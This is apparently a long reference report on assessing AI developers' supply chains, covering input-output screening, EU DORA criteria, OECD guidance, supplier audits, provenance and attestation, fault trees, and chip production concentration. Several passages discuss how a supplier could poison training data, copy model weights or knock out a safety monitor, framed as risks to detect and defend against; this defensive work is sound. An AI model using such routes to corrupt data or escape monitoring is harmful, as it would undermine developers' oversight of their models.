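The estimates are crude because they use industry averages. Lenzen points out that a dollar of electricity counts as the same amount of energy whether an aluminium smelter or a travel agency buys it, though the two pay different prices. Shipbuilding is one industry in the Australian table, so navy vessels and aluminium dinghies get the same figure per dollar. Even the most detailed US tables have only a little over 400 industries. Imports get the same figures as domestic products. *A Physically Extended EEIO Framework for Material Efficiency Assessment*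 (Liddell, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) calls the reliance on money values one of the method's main limitations, but found good data on physical output for only 48 of 263 goods-producing industries in the United States.

These errors partly cancel out when an analyst adds up many inputs. According to Lenzen, single entries in the matrix are mostly 20 to 80 per cent uncertain, but the resulting energy totals are only about 10 to 20 per cent uncertain. Truncation errors don't cancel, because leaving out a supplier always lowers the total.

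Yang and colleagues argued in 2017 that the hybrid method can be less accurate, because the error from averaging can outweigh the truncation error it removes. A reply, *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, defends the method partly by examining how quickly the contributions of successive tiers shrink, which the dominant eigenvalue of *A* measures. In the two-industry example the eigenvalue is 0.5, so each distant tier adds about half as much as the tier before it. If it were 0.1, an analyst could stop at an early tier and miss little. The reply reports that its model economy has an eigenvalue close to those of real economies, while the model used by Yang and colleagues does not.

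The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has measured the full emissions of a real supply chain. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, note that most estimates of truncation error use an artificially constructed complete system as the benchmark. But the dispute matters less for screening than for the final total. A path that looks ten times larger than another is probably worth examining first even if both estimates are 50 per cent off.

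### How the EU chose 19 technology providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses the risk that many financial firms depend on the same few technology companies. It lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a provider as critical and oversee it directly. Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and the authorities use these registers to screen for critical providers.

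The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the criteria. The authorities begin with numerical thresholds, and they count only services that support a financial firm's "critical or important functions". A provider has to meet all of these conditions:

- In at least one category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, it serves at least 10 per cent of the firms, and its clients hold at least 10 per cent of the category's assets.
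- Its clients include one bank of global systemic importance, or three banks of systemic importance within the EU, or one of the latter with an importance score above 3,000.
- Its clients also include one piece of market infrastructure that national authorities class as systemic, such as a trading venue or a central counterparty (a firm that guarantees trades between others), or three other systemic firms that are not banks.
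- For at least 10 per cent of the firms in some category, either no other provider has the capacity to take over its service or moving to another provider would be highly difficult.

The authorities then assess the remaining providers by judgement. They consider how badly clients would suffer if the service stopped, whether the provider relies on the same subcontractors as others, and whether its systemic clients depend on one another. They also consider how essential the service is to the clients' work and whether real alternatives exist. They assess subcontractors in the same way and can designate them too.

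The authorities published their list on 18 November 2025. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that it has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. If the EU's financial firms had at least the 15,000 direct suppliers found in 2022, the screen picked at most one in about 800. In the detailed study that follows, the authorities will assess whether each company's risk management and governance are good enough to keep its services running, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

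*Commission calls for comments on criticality criteria under DORA* (2023), by the law firm Linklaters, points out that the 10 per cent threshold in the Commission's draft can give odd results because the EU has far more investment firms than central counterparties. A provider needs only one client to reach 10 per cent of a category of ten firms, but 500 clients in a category of 5,000. The final regulation kept the threshold.

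Linklaters also notes that the result depends on how financial firms judge which of their own functions are important, and calls the approach "pseudo-scientific". The authorities had met this problem in their 2022 survey, where firms marked some functions as critical that seemed unlikely to be. They also had to work out which names in the data referred to the same company, much as researchers who map the AI supply chain do.

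A more basic limitation for AI safety is that DORA's screen is designed to find services whose interruption would hurt the whole financial sector. A small software company might serve two large banks and have administrator access to their payment systems. It would fail the 10 per cent test, and also the substitutability test if other companies could easily replace it, yet an attacker who broke into it could corrupt both banks' records. Leaving this company off the list is defensible in a law about the resilience of an entire sector, but less so for an AI developer that copied the criteria, because corrupt data and stolen weights do harm even when the supplier is small and easy to replace.

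### What the OECD asks AI companies to do

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sets voluntary standards for multinational companies, published a method specifically for AI in February 2026. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) addresses three groups: suppliers of inputs such as data, code and computing; companies that develop or operate AI systems; and companies that use them.

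A company starts with a broad scoping exercise to find where its risks are likely to be most significant. A developer does this by keeping a register of its AI systems and reading about their known risks in sources such as incident databases, court cases, regulators' reports and complaints from workers. If a developer can't assess every system in depth, the OECD suggests a questionnaire for all new systems and a closer examination of any that show signs of high risk. The company should repeat the scoping regularly and whenever something important changes, such as when it enters a new country or takes on new business partners.

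The company then examines the most significant risks in its own operations and business relationships and ranks them by severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and how fully it can be undone. Reversibility is broader than substitutability because it also applies to stolen weights and poisoned data.

If an AI system carries one risk that is severe but improbable and another that is mild but common, the OECD advises the developer to monitor both and have procedures ready for whichever it judges more significant at the time. This advice suits suppliers of safety-relevant inputs, whose risks will often be improbable but severe.

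The guidance is less specific than DORA, though, about which suppliers to study closely. The questionnaire covers a company's AI systems, and a similar flagging procedure covers its sales. For suppliers, the OECD recommends a pre-qualification process where feasible and particularly emphasizes companies that label data. Each company sets its own thresholds for high risk, so two developers with the same suppliers could both follow the guidance and select different ones. The guidance also leaves the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of hardware components to separate OECD documents, so a developer that relied on it alone could overlook much of its chip supply chain.

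Australia's official contact point for the OECD's business standards (AusNCP) calls the OECD's AI due diligence guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management (*OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). OECD Watch, a civil society network that campaigned for stronger wording, values the guidance's six-step method and its emphasis on consulting the people affected, but says it fails to list the wide range of harms that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and society. The network also criticises the OECD for not singling out governments as users of AI, and as possible misusers under repressive regimes, and for not spelling out the gaps in other AI laws and standards.

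The OECD says it avoided tying the guidance to particular risks so that it would not go out of date, though the guidance includes a short list of high-risk uses, such as weapons development and criminal justice. OECD Watch's objection matters for a screen because a company that chooses its own risk categories will miss suppliers in any category it overlooks. A minimum list would at least ensure that every company asks about the theft of model weights, for example. Companies could add to the list as new risks appeared.

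### Why spending is a poor guide to safety

Input-output analysis works for emissions because spending is a tolerable proxy for them. In the two-industry example, a dollar of energy causes eight times the emissions of a dollar of equipment. Even with differences that large, a supplier that receives one ten-thousandth of the budget will rarely account for much of the total emissions, so an analyst can usually study it last.

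The harm an AI supplier can cause does not depend on how much the developer pays it. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on cloud computing and $100,000 on a set of expert-written chemistry answers. If it screens only the suppliers that make up 95 per cent of its spending, it will miss the company that wrote the answers, yet one employee there could poison the data. Open-source software is an even clearer case. The developer pays nothing for it, so a ranking by spending would put its maintainers last or leave them out.

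Distance along the supply chain also matters less for safety than for emissions. Emissions shrink from tier to tier because each tier's inputs are worth less than its output, but a poisoned dataset can pass from a labelling company to a data broker and then to a developer with every harmful example intact. Someone along the way may filter the data or mix it with clean data, but nothing guarantees this. An assessment that stops at direct suppliers could therefore miss a far larger share of the risk than of the emissions, and there is no national table for estimating what it missed.

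Another difficulty is that industry averages can hide rare defects. An average can be good enough for estimating total emissions, because all suppliers contribute to the total and errors in opposite directions offset each other. But a typical labelling company does not poison data, and ten careful companies do not make up for one that lets a saboteur in. Expected harms do add up across suppliers, but one improbable failure that the average hides may dominate the sum.

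The useful part of the hybrid method is its order of work. Investigators first make a rough estimate for every supplier they can identify, use those estimates to decide which suppliers to study closely, and then replace the estimates for those suppliers with evidence. For safety, the rough estimate should be based on what a supplier can do to a model rather than what it is paid.

### Questions for a safety screen

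The four questions below were put together for this reference and have not been tested on real suppliers. They combine the earlier distinction between leaks, corruption and interruptions with DORA's focus on clients that share a supplier.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Could the supplier copy model weights, or could someone who broke into it? | The developer's access records | If yes, study it |
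| Could it add or change training data without the developer noticing? | Data contracts and file histories | If yes, study it |
| If it stopped work today, would a safety control fail before a substitute was ready? | Engineers' records of what each control depends on | If yes, study it |
| How many AI developers does it serve? | Client lists, press reports and supply chain maps | The more it serves, the sooner to study it |

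A yes to any of the first three questions is enough to select a supplier for close study, whatever it charges. DORA requires all its conditions to be met because a provider with few clients or many competitors poses less danger to the sector as a whole. Stolen weights do the same damage whether they were copied from a small cloud company or a large one, so requiring a second condition here would only make the screen miss risky suppliers.

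The number of developers a supplier serves determines how soon it should be studied, but not whether it should be studied at all. If five developers use a labelling company's data, a fault in its work can reach five models, so studying it is more urgent than studying a labelling company with one customer. A catering company that feeds the staff of all five developers does not need study, because it has no way to affect their models.

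The second question, about training data, should cover the people who rank a model's answers and the websites from which a developer collects text, as well as companies that sell finished datasets. The first question should also cover suppliers of free software, because their updates can run on the machines that hold the weights. If nearly every software supplier then falls under the first question, the developer can narrow it by asking what each supplier could do without the developer's approval. An update that the developer's engineers inspect and install by hand would then rank below one that installs itself.

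The answer to all three questions would probably be no for TSMC, because it does not handle weights or training data, and existing data centres would keep running if its factories closed. The screen would leave out one of the most important companies in the industry. That is mostly the right result for a screen aimed at safety rather than business continuity, but a developer worried about tampering with the chips themselves would have to add a question about it.

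The developer should answer the screening questions from its own records where it can. A supplier that knows a yes will lead to an investigation has a reason to say no, and it may not know what its own subcontractors can do. The developer can ask the suppliers it selects for detailed study to name those subcontractors, then ask the same questions about each one. This allows the screen to trace access to the third or fourth tier without covering every supplier in between. The European authorities covered only one level of subcontractors in their 2022 analysis because the data were too poor to go further.

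### How many risky suppliers a screen can miss

Suppose a developer has 200 suppliers, of which 10 are high-risk. Its screen catches 80 per cent of the high-risk suppliers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, but they show how such errors add up:

| | High-risk | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

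Investigators would do 27 detailed studies instead of 200 and find eight of the ten high-risk suppliers, assuming that a detailed study always recognises one. About 70 per cent of the flagged suppliers would be false alarms. Even so, the screen would raise the share of detailed studies that find a high-risk supplier from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent.

The developer doesn't know that two high-risk suppliers remain among the 173. To check, it could draw 30 of them at random and study those as well. The chance that the sample contains neither of the two is

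(143/173) × (142/172) ≈ 0.68

so the chance of finding at least one is about 32 per cent. An even chance would take 51 studies, and a 95 per cent chance would take 134, which is most of the work that the screen was supposed to save.

Finding no high-risk suppliers in a sample is also weak evidence that the screen works. Even if 15 of the 173 suppliers were high-risk, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. The developer could fairly conclude that the screen had not missed dozens of high-risk suppliers, but the screen could still have missed more than a few.

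If the aim is to find more high-risk suppliers, loosening the screen may be a better use of the money than studying a random sample of unflagged suppliers. Suppose a looser screen catches nine of the ten high-risk suppliers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 190. It flags 9 + 38 = 47 suppliers, so 20 extra studies find one more high-risk supplier. Studying 20 randomly chosen unflagged suppliers instead would find 0.23 on average. The random sample is for checking whether the screen has a blind spot, since a developer that never studies unflagged suppliers cannot learn how many high-risk ones it misses.

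The rule for combining questions affects the errors just as much. For example, two questions might each catch 80 per cent of high-risk suppliers and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest, with independent errors. A screen that flags only suppliers that fail both would catch, on average, 6.4 of the ten high-risk suppliers and wrongly flag about two others. A screen that flags suppliers that fail at least one would catch 9.6 and wrongly flag about 36. The strict rule suits a regulator that can oversee only a few companies, while the loose rule suits a developer if missing a single high-risk supplier could do it serious harm.

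In practice, however, errors are seldom independent. Questions about annual spending and contract length would probably both miss the same small data supplier, so the second question adds little. Questions about access and safety controls are more likely to correct each other because they draw on different records. The random sample can also miss suppliers. If investigators draw it from the payment ledger, it cannot include a free dataset or a subcontractor that the developer has never paid, however many studies they do.

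## What does a detailed study of one supplier involve?

A detailed study of a supplier starts from a particular harm. Suppose a coarse screen has flagged a labelling company because its staff could change training data without the developer noticing. Investigators could ask whether a single employee could slip harmful examples into a delivery, and whether anyone would find them before training. Whether the company is safe in general is too broad a question to investigate. With the narrower question, they can focus on who can edit a finished file and who checks it, and spend little time on the company's finances.

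How much the answer matters depends on how the developer uses the data. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a method for identifying an organisation's most vital systems and components. An AI developer could use the same idea to check labels that train a filter for dangerous requests much more strictly than labels that train a tool for reading receipts.

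### Tracing the supplier's own suppliers

The labelling company may hand work to subcontractors, buy text from a broker and keep its files with a cloud provider. Any of these companies might be able to change the data, so investigators need to know about them. NIST (2026) released the final version of a short guide to this kind of research in July. The guide (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026) lists five subjects to investigate: foreign ownership or influence, the origin of products and their parts, resilience, basic cybersecurity, and the tiers of suppliers further up the chain.

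In an earlier draft, NIST (2024) advised buyers to check whether several of their direct suppliers depend on the same company, and warned that cost and difficulty rise exponentially with each tier. If every company had 20 suppliers, a study of the labelling company would cover 20 firms in the first tier below it, 400 in the second and 8,000 in the third. To trace poisoned data, investigators need to examine only the organisations that handled the examples.

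Even public data can have an unclear origin. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, gives the example of a university website offering datasets for download. The university may have made the datasets itself, or it may let outsiders upload anything. To find out who is behind each source, Sherman recommends "Know Your Supplier" checks, modelled partly on banks' checks on their customers.

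Research of this kind can establish who owns a supplier, where it operates and which companies it depends on, but it reveals little about how carefully those companies work. NIST calls this information the minimum a buyer should know, yet many organisations have not gathered it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared 23 agencies with seven practices from NIST's guidance on supply chain risk. According to GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020), none had fully adopted all seven and 14 had adopted none. Only three had a full approach to documenting their supply chains.

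The agencies most often blamed a lack of federal guidance, although NIST had issued some in 2015. When GAO later assessed the Defense Department, it found four of the seven practices fully in place and three partly in place. These checks compared agencies' policies and procedures with the guidance, so they show how few agencies followed it in 2020, but not whether following it prevents failures.

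### Checking documents against workers' accounts

Investigators next read the supplier's contracts and records. A contract shows whether the labelling company may subcontract, whether it must report a break-in and whether the developer may inspect its work. File histories show who changed a file and when, as long as the system recorded every change and nobody could edit the history afterwards. Documents can't show whether people follow the rules in them, so investigators also interview managers and workers.

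Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, has made this comparison at several labelling companies. It studies working conditions rather than data security, but its reports show how such a study works. The researchers collect public information, ask managers for documents, and hold paid, confidential interviews of about an hour each with workers. They award up to ten points for meeting standards on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company gets a point only if it provides enough evidence, so a missing point may mean a breach or a lack of proof.

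Sama, which labels data in Kenya and Uganda, met none of the standards when Fairwork first assessed it. Fairwork (2023) listed excessive surveillance and a culture of fear among the problems. Sama then provided more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, which raised its score to 5. Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24, and the score fell to 3. Fairwork had given credit for promises in 2023 but counted only changes Sama had made in practice in 2025, so the lower score doesn't prove that conditions got worse. Fairwork also found that some conditions had improved.

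In interviews at Sama, workers said that compulsory meetings and correcting rejected tasks could fall outside their paid hours. After Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its overtime policy and informed staff, and Fairwork accepted the change as enough to earn a point. Only later interviews can show whether managers apply the new policy.

Interviews can establish that a practice exists, but seldom how common it is. Fairwork interviewed 32 people from a workforce of more than 3,000 at Sama, and found them through unions, its own contacts and social media. It had more evidence for its study of Appen, another large labelling company, which scored 4. At Appen's site in the Philippines, Fairwork (2025) conducted 14 interviews and received 129 survey responses, from about 9 per cent of the workforce. One in five respondents struggled to meet their targets. Fairwork did not try to build a representative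 sample, and people who volunteer for a survey may be unhappier or more confident than their colleagues.

An investigator worried about sabotage would ask, for example, whether workers share passwords and whether reviewers ever skip files to meet a deadline. A saboteur is unlikely to confess, but colleagues can explain how much one person could change without being noticed, and they may know about shortcuts that managers are unaware of.

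### How reliable are site visits?

A visit lets investigators compare a supplier's description of its work with what happens on site. At a labelling company, they can check whether a second person reviews each file and whether anyone could carry a copy out of the building. But staff may behave differently while visitors are present, and the visitors may have reasons not to look closely. Most of what researchers know about these problems comes from studying factories.

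In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Campaigners have collected similar cases, for instance in Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025), but a collection of failures can't show how often audits fail.

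*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers a broader sample of nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. The average audit listed 6.5 violations. Audits listed 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for them than when the buyer did, and 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the supplier before. Teams with more training found more violations. Auditors also found slightly more on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but that difference could have been chance.

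The analysis compared different audits of the same supplier, so lasting differences between factories don't explain these results. But Short and colleagues knew only how many violations the auditors had reported, not how many existed. If every audit team had missed the same locked exit, it would not appear in the data.

Researchers at Cornell University looked at whether auditors had received honest information. Their summary in The Conversation, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, reports that about 45 per cent of 40,458 factory audits in 13 countries were unreliable. AsiaGlobal Online notes that even when auditors suspect deception, they have limited power to challenge it.

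The most informative study checked auditors' reports against independent measurements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers left 240 under the old system and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these 240 factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors had probably skipped some of the tests.

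For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the plants cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Because the plants received all the changes together, the overall result doesn't show which mattered most.

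An AI developer could apply these findings fairly cheaply by choosing and paying auditors directly and sending a different one each time. It could also copy the rechecks by having its own staff relabel a random sample of every delivery. This would work well for common faults, such as careless labels, but poorly for rare ones. If a saboteur had hidden 200 poisoned examples among a million, a random sample of 1,000 would have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the person relabelling a poisoned example might not recognise it.

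### Technical evidence of origin and integrity

Investigators can check some claims about files and machines without relying on anyone's account. A dataset provenance record lists where each part of a dataset came from, who collected or labelled it, and what they changed. The supplier ties the record to the files by adding a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents, and altering a single letter in the file produces a different hash. If the developer calculates the hash on delivery and gets the same string, it has received the file that the record describes.

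The description may still be false. If an employee adds poisoned examples and records them as a colleague's routine work, the record will look in order and the hashes will match.

A digital signature is evidence of who released a file. The company releasing it keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a model file, for example, the company calculates the file's hash and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key released the file and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's draft guide recommends signing bills of materials, the lists of a product's components, for the same reason.

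A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe. In 2020, thousands of organisations installed an update to network software from the company SolarWinds that gave attackers a hidden way in. The update's signature was genuine because the attackers had planted their code before SolarWinds signed the update. Similarly, a developer that unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data will put a valid signature on a harmful model.

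Hardware attestation uses signatures to check what software a computer has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip, and when the machine starts, it calculates hashes of the software it loads. Before a developer runs its model on a rented machine, it sends the machine a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign that number together with the hashes. The random number proves that the reply isn't a copy of an old one. If the hashes match software that the developer has approved, the developer sends the key that decrypts its model weights. If a cloud employee had loaded a program for copying the weights, the machine would fail this check. But attestation can't reveal a flaw in the approved software, and the developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

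None of these tools addresses harmful data from an authorised supplier. Sherman similarly considers access controls and encryption adequate for many risks to AI data but not for poisoning. Dealing with poisoning requires screening the data for suspicious examples and testing how the trained model behaves.

Investigators can test the filters too. With the consent of the labelling company's management, they could add 50 harmless but recognisable examples to a delivery and count how many the reviewers at each company find. If the reviewers find only five, the filters are too weak. Even if they find all 50, a careful attacker might still get through by making examples that are harder to recognise.

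### Fault trees and rehearsals

The last step is to work out what would happen if the supplier failed, and then to test it. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the event to be avoided and branches down into its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the event, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. The investigator keeps dividing causes until reaching failures whose probability someone can estimate.

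Suppose a developer runs its monitoring program on two clouds, A and B, either of which could carry it alone. Each cloud has a 0.01 chance of failing during some period. Both need the same identity service, which checks that programs are what they claim to be, and it has a 0.001 chance of failing. The tree for a loss of monitoring is then

monitoring fails = identity service fails OR (A fails AND B fails)

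A cut set is any group of failures that together cause the event at the top. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. The failures of cloud A and the identity service form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because losing the identity service alone is enough. The two minimal cut sets in this tree are the failure of the identity service and the combined failure of clouds A and B. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

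If the three failures are independent, the chance of losing monitoring is

0.001 + (1 − 0.001) × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

The shared identity service accounts for 0.001 of this, or about 91 per cent. Halving each cloud's failure rate would reduce the total by 7 per cent, while halving the identity service's would reduce it by 45 per cent.

The result depends on tracing the supply chain correctly. An investigator who missed the identity service would put the chance of failure at 0.0001, one-eleventh of the correct figure. The tree may also leave out a common cause of failures. If one in ten of cloud A's failures came from a faulty update that also brought down cloud B, the chance of failure would rise to about 0.002.

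Sabotage is harder to quantify because attackers choose their targets. But cut sets are useful even without probabilities, since they show what an attacker would have to achieve. For the labelling company, one minimal cut set might contain an employee who adds poisoned examples, a reviewer who misses them and a filter that lets them through. If the employee could also edit files after the review, the reviewer would drop out of the set and the attacker would face one fewer obstacle.

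A rehearsal tests whether the tree is right. Engineers can block the identity service in a test system and watch whether the model halts or keeps running unmonitored. They may find that the program for restarting the monitor also needs the identity service, a dependency nobody had written down. A successful rehearsal shows only that the system survived that failure under those conditions.

To rehearse for corrupt data, the developer could pretend that everything the labelling company delivered in March is suspect, and time how long its engineers take to find every model trained on it.

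### Relying on suppliers' statements

Investigators can rarely repeat all these steps for the supplier's own suppliers, so they usually have to rely on what each company reports about the one before it. A 2025 paper by Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, also called *AI Supply Chains*, studied how much accuracy is lost by relying on one kind of report, the explanation of a model's output.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues give the example of an employer that scores job applicants with an AI tool that relies on other companies' models. The tool's developer has to explain a score but can't examine the upstream models. Each company therefore describes its own model with a linear approximation, which estimates how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. It passes the approximation to the next company, which combines it with its own. The researchers compared the result with the explanation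 that someone with access to the whole system would produce.

They first proved a limit on the error for a straight chain of *d* models. If *e* is the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, the expected squared error at the end is at most

*C*^(*d* − 1) × *e* + *K* × (1 + *C* + *C*² + … + *C*^(*d* − 2))

where *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy each company's estimates are. If *C* is 2, each additional company doubles the contribution of the original error and also adds errors of its own. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain whenever *C* is greater than 1.

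They then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, varying the number of tiers of models and the number of upstream models each one used. In each of 50 trials, they trained the networks from scratch and compared explanations for 100 inputs. Adding tiers or upstream models made the passed-on explanation diverge further from the one based on full access. An applicant who followed the passed-on explanation to get a better score would have had to change more than necessary.

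Statements about security or data quality are not linear approximations, so neither the proof nor the simulations apply to them directly. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues still think their result calls for care with any information that companies pass along a chain. Their model may be too optimistic here, because it assumes honest companies whose errors are random, while a real supplier has a reason to leave out bad news.

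For explanations, they suggest either keeping chains short or requiring upstream companies to be more accurate as chains get longer. A developer could do something similar by asking for the original file histories and test results instead of each company's summary of them. The developer should also give less weight to a labelling company's assurances about a subcontractor than to its statements about its own staff.

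### When suppliers refuse access

Sama agreed to take part in Fairwork's second study, but did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff. A paying customer has more influence than a university project, but mostly over its direct suppliers. A developer can negotiate a right to inspect a labelling company, but it usually has no contract with that company's subcontractors and so no right to inspect them.

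One remedy is to require the labelling company to obtain inspection rights from its own suppliers and extend them to the developer. A small subcontractor that needs the business might agree, but a large cloud provider is less likely to, because losing the labelling company as a customer would matter little to it.

Laws can strengthen the buyer's position. DORA, the EU law on technology risks in finance, requires contracts for critical services to give financial firms and their regulators rights of access, inspection and audit. It does not cover AI developers as buyers. The Cornell researchers argue that their findings may justify replacing voluntary supply chain checks with mandatory ones and giving workers and unions a larger role. Their argument concerns labour standards, but workers who can report problems without fear would also help an investigation into data quality.

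Suppliers have reasonable objections to inspections. A cloud provider can argue that an inspector might see other customers' data, and that a detailed report on its defences would help attackers. A labelling company may have promised its clients not to reveal their names or instructions. If ten customers each demand an annual audit, the supplier has to host ten visits a year that mostly check the same things.

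Pooled audits would address some of these objections. Several developers could pay into a common fund, as in Gujarat, and have an independent body assign one auditor, who would keep the supplier's secrets and report only the findings. The supplier would host one visit instead of ten. But the developers would again be relying on a summary, so they should at least agree in advance on what the auditor will test and have someone else recheck part of the work.

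If a supplier still refuses, the developer can follow Fairwork's rule and give no credit for what it can't verify. A refusal doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but it leaves the developer with only the estimate from the coarse screen. The developer can then limit what the supplier can do, for example by using the labelling company's work to train the receipt reader but not the filter for dangerous requests.

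## Which steps of chip production depend on one or a few companies?

Chip suppliers can refuse access more easily than most suppliers, because an AI developer usually has no contract with them and needs them far more than they need it. Several steps in making an AI processor each depend mainly on one company, so the time needed to replace that company matters more than its market share. For safety, the main question is whether a supplier could change what a chip does.

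### Design, lithography and fabrication

Chip designers design a processor's circuits and have other companies manufacture it. Every leading AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, so each designer's share of the memory supply is a rough measure of who leads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that NVIDIA's chips used about 45 per cent of the world's supply in early 2024 and over 75 per cent by the end of 2025. A developer that could no longer get NVIDIA's chips could turn to AMD, Google or Amazon, but it would have to adapt its software, which might take months if it had never used their chips. It would also still depend on the same factories, because all four designers rely on them.

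A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting its pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report. ASML introduced its main EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first machine for high-volume production in 2018. The next generation took almost ten years of work, and ASML expects chipmakers to start using it for high-volume production in 2027. A company without ASML's experience would probably need at least a decade to develop an EUV machine.

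ASML in turn buys all its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from one company, Carl Zeiss SMT. If Zeiss stopped production for a long time, ASML says it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Chipmakers already own the machines they use, and about 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A halt at ASML or Zeiss would therefore first prevent chipmakers from expanding, and would cut existing production only gradually, as machines broke down and spare parts ran out.

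Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC is by far the largest. Estimates of its market share range from 44 to 90 per cent because they cover different markets. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) counts revenue from all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for cars and televisions. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, also includes companies that make their own non-memory chips. Epoch AI counts only the most advanced processes, which the industry labels 3 to 5 nanometres (nm) and uses for today's leading AI processors.

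| What the share is a share of | TSMC's share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contract chipmaking, by revenue | 72.5% | Second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce |
| A wider market that includes firms making their own chips | 44% (forecast) | 2026 | Zeng |
| Advanced fabrication, 3 to 5 nm | About 90% | 2025 | Epoch AI |

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that the first figure was a record. A rival tracker, Counterpoint Research, had TSMC at 73 per cent a quarter earlier. The third figure is the relevant one for AI, because Samsung's 5.9 per cent of all contract chipmaking and the 5.4 per cent held by SMIC, a Chinese foundry, include many chips that could not replace an AI processor.

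Other companies do have the technology. Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm devices to market in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung is still trying to raise the proportion of usable chips from its 2 nm process, Counterpoint Research says. Moving NVIDIA's designs to a different foundry would also probably take more than a year, even if that foundry had spare capacity. Each process has its own design rules, so engineers would have to redo much of the layout and test it again.

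AI companies have had some protection against a partial shortage of advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12 per cent of these wafers in 2025, while much of the rest went into phones and personal computers. If half of all advanced production had stopped, the remainder would still have been about four times what these four companies needed, and they could have outbid phone makers for it. That protection is shrinking. TrendForce says TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines were fully booked by the second quarter of 2026. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* cites a report in The Information that TSMC had turned down requests from NVIDIA and Broadcom for more AI chips.

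### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a specialised kind of DRAM, the working memory found in almost every computer. Reports on the DRAM market therefore say little about who supplies AI chips, as the figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) illustrate:

| Company | HBM, second quarter of 2025 | HBM, second quarter of 2026 | All DRAM, second quarter of 2026 |
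|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 50% | 25% |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 24% |
| CXMT | – | – | 10% |

Samsung also led the whole DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, with 38 per cent to SK Hynix's 29, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). These shares cover all DRAM, not just AI memory, in which Samsung was not the leader as of the previous quarter.

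The Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated from the HBM shares fell from about 0.48 to 0.39 in a year. The market is still highly concentrated, but the change shows that one supplier can take over from another. The change was partly due to technical problems at SK Hynix with HBM4, the newest generation. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that these problems had delayed mass production there to the third quarter. Samsung passed its customer tests first, began shipping and raised its planned volume.

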